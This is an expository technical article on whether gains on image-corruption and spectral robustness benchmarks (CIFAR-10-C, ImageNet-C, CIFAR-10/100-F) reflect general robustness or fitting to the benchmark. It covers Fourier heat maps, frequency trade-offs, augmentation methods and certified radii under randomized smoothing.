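# Robustness gains on synthetic spectral benchmarks: general robustness or fit to the benchmark?

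## Image corruptions, spatial frequency and what a robustness score measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "frog" or "lorry". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled example pictures. Researchers then measure accuracy on separate test pictures, usually gathered in the same way as the training pictures. Pictures from everyday use may be noisier, blurrier or foggier, and accuracy on them can fall a long way. Robustness is the ability to keep classifying correctly under such changes. Researchers often measure it by editing ordinary test pictures with software and counting the errors. Spectral benchmarks do this by adding artificial noise at chosen spatial frequencies, or roughly, chosen degrees of fineness. Several training methods raise scores on such tests by wide margins. It is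 harder to measure whether the resulting classifiers cope better with changed conditions in general or only with the kinds of disturbance in the tests.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) lists lighting, camera quality and photo editing as everyday causes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates synthetic shifts from natural ones. Researchers make synthetic shifts by editing existing test images, for instance by adding noise or simulated snow. Natural shifts come from unedited images gathered under other conditions. Examples include ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the test set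 of the large photograph collection ImageNet, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied scenes.

Synthetic shifts are convenient because a formula defines them exactly and can be applied to any image. Natural shifts can involve scene composition, object types and lighting at once, and nobody can write them as a formula.

A corruption is an algorithmic change to an image that leaves its correct label unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the corruption robustness of a classifier $h$ as its average accuracy on corrupted pictures:

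$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(h(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the ordinary data, and $c$ a corruption drawn from a set $C$, with weights that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. This definition averages over corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change an attacker could find. Nobody has a list of everything in $C$, so a benchmark uses a short list instead, and a score on that list is informative about robustness to $C$ only to the extent that the list resembles $C$.

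### How CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C work

The two standard short lists start from two standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten categories, each only 32 pixels square. ImageNet has about 1.2 million much larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran the test pictures through fifteen corruption types in four categories:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
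- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, so every test image has 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, the corruptions also vary within a severity; the fog, for example, is different on every image. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites a rise in classification error from 22% on the usual ImageNet test set to 64% on ImageNet-C.

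Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on the benchmark to indicate general gains in robustness because its corruptions are "diverse and numerous". But they discouraged training on the fifteen corruption types and warned that fitting them directly would lead researchers to overestimate robustness. For development, they supplied four additional types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

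On CIFAR-10-C the usual score is the plain average error over all types and severities. ImageNet-C has a more elaborate one, the mean corruption error or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does), so the formula divides a classifier's errors on each type by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, and then averages the fifteen ratios:

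$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. A lower score is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100%. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7% with ordinary training.

The two scores can lead to different conclusions, because a ratio gives great weight to corruption types on which the baseline makes few errors. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on noisy pictures and compared it with an ordinarily trained one, which also served as their mCE baseline. Average accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 77% to 83%, but the mCE only fell from 100 to 98. Error on shot noise fell to about a quarter of the baseline's (from 32% to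 8%), but error on fog rose to nearly three times the baseline's (from 10% to 28%), which cancelled much of the gain in mCE. With adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, average accuracy improved to 81% while the mCE worsened to 108.

Baselines also vary between papers. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) lists the same ResNet-50 with an mCE of 0.753 and of 1.00. The lower figure uses AlexNet as the baseline and the released ImageNet-C files, which carry a light JPEG compression on top of every corruption. The higher figure uses the network itself as the baseline, on twelve corruption types without the extra compression. mCEs are therefore comparable only when they share a baseline and image files. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also gives the plain average, which does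 not depend on a baseline but still depends on the image files.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across a picture. A grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels might brighten gradually from black at the left edge to white in the middle, then darken back to black at the right. This gradient completes one cycle across the picture, so its frequency is 1. A checkerboard of single-pixel squares on the same grid completes a cycle every two pixels, which gives sixteen cycles across and sixteen down, the fastest variation the grid allows. In a photograph, broad areas of sky or shadow are mostly low-frequency, while sharp edges, fur and grain contribute high frequencies.

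The two-dimensional Fourier transform separates a picture into waves like these. For a square picture $I$ with $N$ pixels on each side it gives one complex number $F(u,v)$ for each combination of a horizontal frequency $u$ and a vertical frequency $v$. The inverse transform, which *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives for rectangular pictures too, adds the waves up again and recovers the picture exactly:

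$$I(x,y)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v=0}^{N-1}e^{2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}\,F(u,v)$$

The magnitude $|F(u,v)|$ is the wave's amplitude, or strength. The angle of $F(u,v)$ is the wave's phase, which sets where the light and dark bands fall. Phase carries most of what makes a picture recognisable, which Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) treat as widely accepted in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. Power is the square of amplitude, and the energy in a frequency band is the sum of the power there.

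Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* notes that amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, where $f=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ is the overall frequency of a wave. Power therefore falls roughly as $1/f^2$. Papers sometimes confuse the two; Sun and colleagues, for example, give the power exponent of about 2 for the amplitude spectrum. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) reports amplitude exponents between 0.8 and 1.5 for natural scenes, most often near 1.2, so the typical power exponent is about 2.4. Even with a power exponent of exactly 2, the waves with frequencies from 1 to 4 in a picture 32 pixels wide make up only about a sixteenth of those with frequencies up to 16 but hold about half the energy, leaving average brightness aside.

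Gaussian noise, by contrast, adds an independent random amount to every pixel, and its expected power is the same at every frequency. The photograph's amplitude at frequency 16 is about a sixteenth of its amplitude at frequency 1, so the noise is about sixteen times stronger relative to the photograph at frequency 16. Yin and colleagues therefore call a corruption high-frequency or low-frequency only in comparison with natural images, and by that standard Gaussian noise is high-frequency. Spectral benchmarks make the frequency a controlled variable. Sun and colleagues introduced CIFAR-10/100-F, which has 192 test sets for CIFAR-10 and another 192 for CIFAR-100, the 100-category version. Each test set is centred on one frequency.

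### The augmentations that recur

Many attempts to improve these scores rely on augmentation, the random transformation of training images. The simplest method, Gaussian noise augmentation, chooses a noise strength at random up to some maximum and adds noise of that strength to every pixel. This tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Patch Gaussian, from Lopes and colleagues, adds the noise only inside a randomly placed square, so the rest of the picture keeps its fine detail. On one CIFAR-10 network, ordinary accuracy was 96.2% without either method, 94.1% with Gaussian noise and 96.6% with Patch Gaussian.

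In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) used automated search to choose image transformations. They built policies from pairs of operations such as rotation and shearing, each with a probability and a strength, and kept the policy with the highest validation accuracy. They were optimising for ordinary images, so any effect on corrupted ones was a by-product.

AugMix is designed specifically to improve robustness to corruptions. It passes an image separately through three random chains of one to three simple operations, blends the three results with random weights, and then blends that mixture with the original to keep the final image from differing too much from it. It also adds a consistency loss, a training term that penalises different predictions on the original and on two such mixtures. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which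 masks a patch of the image), as well as noise and blur, so that no operation would duplicate an ImageNet-C corruption. On one network, AugMix cut the average CIFAR-10-C error from 27.5% to 10.9%.

DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), passes each picture through an image-to-image neural network whose weights have been randomly distorted. The output still shows the same object, but with distortions that would be hard to design by hand. DeepAugment lowers ResNet-50's mCE to 60.4%, or to 53.6% when combined with AugMix. Researchers still use both methods as baselines, for example in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025).

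### Three explanations of a higher score

Here, a defence is any change to training or architecture intended to raise accuracy on shifted or corrupted images. If a defence lowers the error on a corruption benchmark, the most welcome explanation is broad invariance, meaning that the network's predictions now depend less on the low-level detail that many kinds of disturbance alter. ImageNet-C was created in the hope that a better score would indicate this.

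A less welcome one is benchmark fitting, in which the improvement extends only to the benchmark's own family of corruptions and to similar disturbances. This can happen even when the exact test corruptions are left out of training, as Mintun and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They trained several CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a single basic transformation, by overlaying randomly transformed copies of each picture as AugMix does. They then tested all of them on motion blur, which was not used in training. Classifiers trained with geometric transformations did far better than the baseline, while those trained with colour changes did no better than the baseline. The likely reason is that several slightly shifted copies of a picture look blurred when overlaid, so the geometric transformations gave the classifiers practice on something very close to motion blur.

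The network may also simply be better at classifying ordinary images. A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on foggy ones, even if it has no special resistance to fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Ordinary error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%. But on a companion score that counts only the additional errors caused by corruption, ResNet-50 scored 105% of AlexNet's figure, so corruption hurt it slightly more. Ordinary accuracy cannot explain every gain, however. ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix makes slightly more errors on clean ImageNet pictures than plain ResNet-50, 24.2% against 23.9%, yet its mCE is 23 points lower. The remaining explanations for a result like that are broad invariance and benchmark fitting.

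The benchmark score alone cannot settle it. The explanations differ in what they predict elsewhere:

| Explanation | On corruptions unlike the benchmark's | On natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Broad invariance | Gains of about the same size as on the benchmark | Higher accuracy than performance on ordinary images predicts, at least where the shift alters low-level image quality |
| Benchmark fitting | Gains that shrink towards zero as the corruptions become less similar | Little or no gain |
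| Better on ordinary images | Gains, but only as large as the rise in ordinary accuracy predicts | Gains, again only as large as ordinary accuracy predicts |

More than one explanation can hold for the same defence, so the task is to estimate how much of a gain each accounts for. Mintun and colleagues built the C-bar benchmarks from corruption types chosen to look different from the original fifteen. Taori and colleagues correct for ordinary accuracy with a measure they call effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected from its ordinary accuracy. In the table, the comparison with unlike corruptions separates invariance from fitting more cleanly than the comparison with natural shifts, because a natural shift may change the objects and scenes as well as the image quality. A network could be insensitive to noise, blur and fog of every kind and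 still fail to recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting.

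## What frequency content predicts about robustness, and where the prediction fails

Training on one disturbance can improve robustness to another, as geometric transformations did for motion blur. Researchers often use frequency content to predict when this will happen, reasoning that a network robust to one corruption should also be robust to another that disturbs the same spatial frequencies. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that this prediction works fairly well for noise but fails badly for fog. This matters because spectral benchmarks are informative about everyday corruptions only if robustness to one disturbance in a frequency band extends to others in that band.

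### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues test a network on one frequency at a time and plot the results as a Fourier heat map. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a horizontal frequency $i$ and a vertical frequency $j$, and draw the single wave $U_{i,j}$ that has those frequencies. Scale it so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, is 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed strength $v$ and add it to a test picture $X$ or subtract it, at random. The result is $\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$, where $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each colour channel gets its own disturbance.
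3. Do this to many test pictures and record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat for every pair of frequencies, and colour each point on the frequency grid by its error rate, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

Because $v$ is the same across the grid, differences in error come from the wave's frequency, not its strength. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set $v$ to 4, which changes a typical pixel by about an eighth of the range from black to white. Opposite points on the grid describe the same wave, so a picture 32 pixels wide needs only about 500 tests.

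An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but made the network somewhat worse at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues confirmed this with random noise filtered into bands. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two on noise confined to the lowest frequencies, but a far higher error rate on high-frequency noise.

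Researchers still use the heat map as evidence of robustness. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which proposes a way to train networks with few active connections, averages the performance loss over the whole heat map into a single robustness score. The score improved on CIFAR-10, and accuracy improved on a corrupted 100-category version of ImageNet. The paper suggests that the two improvements may be related and leaves a systematic check to future work.

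### The trade-off between high and low frequencies

To compare networks with corruptions, Yin and colleagues also needed a number for how high-frequency a corruption is. They take the change that a corruption $C$ makes to a picture, $C(X)-X$, pass it through a filter $H$ that keeps only high frequencies, and calculate how much of the energy survives:

$$\text{high-frequency fraction}=\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

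They average this fraction over all validation pictures and all five severities. On CIFAR-10, the filter removes every wave whose horizontal or vertical frequency is 2 or less, leaving 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 grid points. Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, so about 0.71 of its energy passes the filter. Fog and contrast changes have much more of their energy in the lowest frequencies. Blur counts as high-frequency because the detail it removes is largely high-frequency.

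The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of their CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over severities. In both training and testing, the inputs to two of the networks first passed through a filter that removed either high frequencies (low-pass) or the lowest ones (high-pass).

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
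| Uncorrupted | 96 | 94 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 74 | 54 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 86 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 89 | 65 | 88 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 86 | 72 | 85 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 69 | 78 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 82 | 88 | 95 |

Gaussian augmentation's gain on shot noise and loss on fog nearly cancelled out in its mCE, and it also lowered accuracy on contrast from 82% to 57%. The low-pass filter had a similar effect. This supports the frequency explanation, because the filter changes only the frequencies that reach the network. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on everything, but much more on noise than on fog. On ImageNet, however, a high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%, while accuracy on Gaussian noise fell from 45% to 40%.

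The proposed mechanism relies on photographs having usable clues at both low frequencies (coarse structure) and high frequencies (fine detail). Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and it reached 50% on fine detail that people can barely see. An ordinary network uses any clues that improve its accuracy. Noise obscures the fine detail, so a network trained on noisy pictures learns to ignore it and depend more on coarse structure. Fog and low contrast disturb the coarse structure, which leaves that network with less usable information.

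The rule has exceptions in this table. Motion blur is a high-frequency corruption by the measure above, yet Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy on it from 81% to 77%. AutoAugment improved on ordinary training for both contrast and shot noise, although Yin and colleagues had removed its contrast and brightness operations. They concluded that a more varied mixture of augmentations can reduce the trade-off, but warned that the AutoAugment network still did worse than the ordinarily trained one at some frequencies.

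### The fog-noise experiment

If frequency content were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise ought to help against fog. Yin and colleagues tried this. They measured how strongly the benchmark's fog changes each frequency in a typical picture, $\sigma_{i,j}$, and built random noise with the same strength at each frequency:

$$\text{fog noise}=\sum_{i,j}z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

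Fog and fog noise have the same average strength at each frequency. A network trained with fog noise became more robust to low-frequency waves, according to its heat map, but less accurate on the fog corruption at every severity. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. Its average over the five severities was 75%, only slightly above the 72% for the network trained on plain Gaussian noise, which doesn't particularly resemble fog.

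Yin and colleagues suggest that networks depend more on low frequencies than on high ones. Accuracy drops much faster when a filter removes the low frequencies, which hold most of a photograph's energy, than when it removes the high ones. A network can therefore learn to ignore fine detail and lose little accuracy, but it can't do the same with coarse structure. This would explain why training on fog noise is harmful, but not why the network's new tolerance of low-frequency waves helped so little against fog.

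### What an amplitude spectrum leaves out

An amplitude spectrum records how much of each wave a disturbance contains but not the wave's phase, so disturbances that look nothing alike can have the same spectrum. For example, a single white dot on a black background has a flat spectrum, and television static has one on average. They look different because the dot's waves all reinforce one another at one point, while the waves in static don't line up anywhere. Fog noise has an independently drawn strength for each wave, so it resembles static with a very coarse grain.

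The spectrum also omits any connection between the disturbance and the picture. Contrast is the clearest case. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness $m$ by the same proportion:

$$C(X)=m+a(X-m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad C(X)-X=-(1-a)(X-m)$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. The change is a faint negative of the picture itself, and it is low-frequency only because photographs are. To cope with it, a network has to recognise the same picture at reduced strength. Practice at ignoring unrelated blotches does not teach that.

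Fog also reduces contrast. The benchmark's version overlays a cloud pattern on the image and then rescales the brightness, which leaves the object fainter. A network that has learned from fog noise to ignore coarse patches of light and dark may also ignore the faint patches that still show the object. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with their results.

The effect of high-frequency detail can also depend on the rest of the picture. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,140 ImageNet pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified and an adversarially trained one classified correctly. Removing the high frequencies corrected up to 31.8% of the ordinary network's errors. They then transplanted those high frequencies onto other pictures that both networks classified correctly. The combined pictures received the source picture's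 wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories.

The selection of pictures exaggerates this difference. The first group started at 0% accuracy, so almost any alteration would correct some of the errors, and pictures that both networks classify correctly are probably harder than most to disrupt. But when Zhang and colleagues split misclassified pictures into high and low frequencies and recombined each picture's own parts, 99.9% were still misclassified, so the splitting and recombining did not itself correct the errors.

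A heat map has the same limitations. Its waves are applied one at a time, cover the whole image and are unrelated to its content. Because networks are nonlinear, their errors on single waves need not add up to their errors on a mixture of waves. Low error in the centre of the map is therefore good evidence that a network tolerates low-frequency waves, but only weak evidence that it tolerates fog.

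### Frequency-based training that helped

Training with frequency disturbances can still raise corruption scores, and later defences such as FourierMix build on this idea. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added single waves to the operations that AugMix draws on. They varied each wave's strength and phase, and chose its frequency evenly from low to high because choosing evenly among all grid points would favour high frequencies. Average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%, while error on uncorrupted images barely changed (5.1% to 5.2%). With waves as the only operation, CIFAR-10-C error was 18.1%, compared with 27.0% for the baseline and 15.2% for geometric operations alone.

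When Soklaski and colleagues added waves to AugMix, the heat maps improved far more than the corruption scores. The addition removed about two thirds of the errors on waves but only about a tenth of the errors on CIFAR-10-C. Averaged over all waves with a norm of 2, the error was 46% for the baseline, 28% for AugMix and 9% for AugMix with waves. On the most harmful wave, adding waves cut AugMix's error from 83% to 15%. At the highest severity of CIFAR-100-C, the gains were largest for noise and digital corruptions, above ten percentage points for several types, while results on contrast and impulse noise got worse. Soklaski and colleagues left open whether robustness to waves in one part of the spectrum reliably indicates robustness to corruptions made up mostly of those waves.

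Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, trained a high-frequency and a low-frequency specialist model, both starting from AugMix, and averaged their predictions. They trained the high-frequency model with Gaussian noise, blur and a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring values in the network's first layer, and the low-frequency model with contrast changes. In tests on 100 ImageNet categories, contrast training left the error on ordinary pictures at 11.8% and improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness, which they had not added to the training.

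They say this contradicts the fog-noise result, since contrast changes are also mainly low-frequency. The two findings are compatible if training on one corruption helps with others that look similar, rather than with others that have a similar spectrum. Contrast training trains a network to recognise faint objects, which it also has to do in fog, while training on fog noise does not.

The combined system had an average corruption error of 25.9%, against 39.1% for a pair of plain AugMix networks. Most of this gain came from the extra augmentation. Training both networks in a pair on noise, blur and contrast together reduced the error to 29.0%, so specialisation and the first-layer penalty account for only about 3 of the 13 percentage points. Gaussian noise and contrast are also among the fifteen ImageNet-C corruption types, so part of the improvement comes from training on corruptions used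 in the test.

Even so, some of the gain carried over to real weather. On DAWN, a collection of road scenes in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, a full-size version averaged 14.5% error, compared with 16.2% for a pair of networks trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. The gains were only 0.7 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and 1.5 points on ObjectNet. Saikia and colleagues call these gains marginal and had expected them to be, because their method doesn't address changes such as an object's pose.

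### Frequency shortcuts

A network can also learn to recognise a category from a small set of frequencies that happens to be sufficient in the training images. Such a frequency shortcut usually corresponds to a simple texture, shape or colour. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for shortcuts in ImageNet networks by reducing images to random subsets of their frequencies, measuring the network's accuracy on each category, and narrowing the search around the best subsets. The final subsets held about 5% of the spectrum. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of window-screen images when they were complete and 94% when they were reduced to the chosen frequencies.

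Categories with shortcuts had higher accuracy than the others on ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, but lower accuracy on ImageNet-R. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to texture, which noise, blur and weather effects largely preserve but cartoons and paintings replace. A network can therefore do well on a corruption benchmark by using clues that fail when the style of the picture changes. The categories with shortcuts also had higher accuracy on ordinary pictures, so some of their advantage on ImageNet-C may be because they are easier to classify, though that would not explain their lower accuracy on ImageNet-R.

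Networks can also learn shortcuts from low frequencies. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which fine texture identifies the category, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. Networks trained on these tasks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, which mostly carry background features such as shading. Even the mildest fog lowered their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 40% under fog and by up to 8% on NICO++, a set of photographs in which familiar objects appear against new backgrounds.

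On CIFAR-10, the networks relied more evenly on different frequencies, so there was no comparable shortcut to remove. Even in the texture tasks, accuracy remained well below its clear-picture level under fog, because fog also disturbs the high frequencies that the filtered networks had come to depend on. The best frequencies to rely on therefore vary with both the task and the corruption, and a preference that raises scores on CIFAR-10-C may not suit another dataset.

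### Does frequency reliance cause robustness?

Correlations across many networks give little support to the idea that relying on low frequencies makes a network more robust. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently. It measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on images stripped of their high frequencies, divided by accuracy on complete images, and high-frequency bias as the same ratio for images stripped of their low frequencies. Low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with robustness on a set of tests that included ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. High-frequency bias correlated positively with robustness on these tests, even though many common corruptions mainly disturb high frequencies.

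Among the networks without adversarial training, low-frequency bias correlated moderately with better robustness, so the overall lack of correlation comes partly from combining two unlike groups. The benefit of high-frequency bias also levelled off early, and even the network with the most of it recognised only 9% of pictures from high frequencies alone. Gavrikov and Keuper also mention that frequency shortcuts in the datasets may have produced some of the improvement.

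Changing a network's frequency preference directly is a stronger test. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (Chan, Ong and Tan, 2022) does this by adding a training term based on the network's Jacobian, here a map of how much a small change in each pixel would alter the training loss. The term favours coarse patterns in this map, or fine ones when its sign is reversed. With the coarse setting, accuracy stayed at 93.1% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and improved on 14 of 19 corruption types. It fell from 75.1% to 73.5% on contrast corruption, as the trade-off predicts, and hardly changed on fog (86.2% to 86.6%).

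The effect was larger in adversarially trained networks. Accuracy on fog was 63.0% without the extra term, 67.2% with a push towards high frequencies and 56.6% with a push towards low ones. The first two figures varied by about four points between runs, so only the drop from the low-frequency push is clear. Brightness is also a low-frequency corruption, but the push towards high frequencies lowered accuracy on it from 83.0% to 81.0%. Chan and colleagues conclude that frequency bias affects robustness and involves a trade-off, and their figures support this as a tendency with exceptions.

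A later intervention produced nearly the opposite pattern. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) took CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, smoothed the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input, and then trained the model further on CIFAR-10. At the strongest setting in their corruption tests, the ResNet-50 version was about a third less sensitive to high frequencies and just as sensitive to low ones. Under the trade-off, it should have gained accuracy on noise and lost accuracy on fog and contrast. Instead, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 26.2% on shot noise, but rose from 88.9% to 91.4% on contrast and from 93.5% to 94.4% on fog.

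The relationship also varied between settings. At a milder setting, results on shot noise were unchanged and those on impulse noise improved from 55.9% to 63.3%. The mismatch may be partly due to how Chang and colleagues measured sensitivity. They gradually blended a frequency band from one photograph into another, so their disturbances had the structure of real pictures, which random noise lacks. Two reasonable measures of sensitivity to the same band can therefore rank networks differently.

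Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both correlation and intervention, but only for adversarial attacks, not common corruptions. They began with networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which resist attacks better than ordinary networks. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with reliance on frequencies between 28 and 56 cycles per picture (a rank correlation of 0.98) and with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87).

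Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on the same bands. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the phase of every frequency outside the chosen band, and they confirmed that reliance had shifted as intended. Training networks to rely on the middle band made them less robust, and stronger training of this kind lowered robustness further. Training them to rely on both bands together also made them less robust. Training them to rely on low frequencies alone improved robustness modestly at most, although their reliance shifted much more than in the networks that imitated the brain. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations and not the main source of the robustness.

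## A spectral benchmark and the defence introduced with it: CIFAR-10/100-F and FourierMix

If reliance on particular frequencies is at most a partial cause of robustness, a defence designed around frequencies, such as FourierMix, also needs tests on other kinds of disturbance. FourierMix alters every frequency of the training images. Its developers published it with their own spectral benchmark, CIFAR-10/100-F, and also tested it on the standard corruption benchmarks, so its gains on a test based on the same ideas can be compared with its gains elsewhere. *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of their 2021 paper, reports a gain more than twice as large on CIFAR-10-F as on CIFAR-10-C.

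### Randomized smoothing and the average certified radius

Sun and colleagues work with certified classifiers, which attach a guarantee to each prediction: no change to the picture below a stated size can alter the answer. The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing. A program adds Gaussian noise to a picture many times over, an ordinary network labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. A small change to the picture barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. If the winning label takes a share $p_A$ of the votes, the runner-up takes $p_B$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the guarantee holds within the certified radius

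$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sun and colleagues cautiously assume that the runner-up takes all the remaining votes, which simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.25$, their setting for CIFAR, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.32 and a 99% vote gives 0.58. They use 100,000 noisy copies and a conservative estimate of $p_A$, so even a unanimous vote gives only about 0.95. These radii correspond to small changes in the picture. A disturbance with a norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR picture, changes each value by about 1% of its range.

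The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of $R$ over the test pictures, with wrong predictions counted as zero. On a corrupted test set, the radius is measured from the corrupted picture, so it describes how much further someone could alter, for example, an already foggy picture without changing the answer. Sun and colleagues average the ACR over all corruption types in a benchmark to get one score.

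ACR combines accuracy with confidence, so ACR and accuracy can change by different amounts. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports both measures for Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10-C. Between the mildest and the most severe corruptions, accuracy fell from 68.6% to 59.6%, a relative drop of 13%, while ACR fell from 0.392 to 0.298, a relative drop of 24%.

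A separate team, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should abandon ACR because easy pictures dominate it. Raising the vote on an easy picture from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it on a hard picture from 0 to 76%. A classifier can therefore gain ACR without getting more pictures right. In their tests, specialised training methods, including one with a consistency loss, had higher ACRs than plain Gaussian augmentation but classified fewer pictures correctly. They also set a new record ACR on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard pictures during training and giving extra weight to easy ones.

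### Certified classifiers and low-frequency corruptions

Sun, Mehra and colleagues sorted the fifteen CIFAR-10-C corruption types into three groups by their amplitude spectra. The high-frequency group contains pixelation, JPEG compression and the three kinds of noise. The middle group contains the four blurs and elastic distortion, and the low-frequency group contains brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast. At the highest severity, certified classifiers lost up to 54% of their ACR on the low-frequency group.

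The supplement to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* gives the average certified radius (ACR) for each corruption type, averaged over severities. SmoothAdv adds adversarial training to Gaussian augmentation, and MACER adds a training term that directly enlarges the certified radius.

| Training | Uncorrupted | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
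| Gaussian augmentation | 0.461 | 0.448 | 0.439 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.483 | 0.451 | 0.222 | 0.175 |
| MACER | 0.539 | 0.509 | 0.477 | 0.232 | 0.185 |

Within the low-frequency group, brightness changes lowered the ACR only slightly, while fog and contrast removed more than half of it. With Gaussian augmentation, the group's other three types (snow, frost and brightness) average 0.393, higher than the middle group's 0.353. The low-frequency group's low score therefore comes mainly from fog and contrast, which both make the object fainter.

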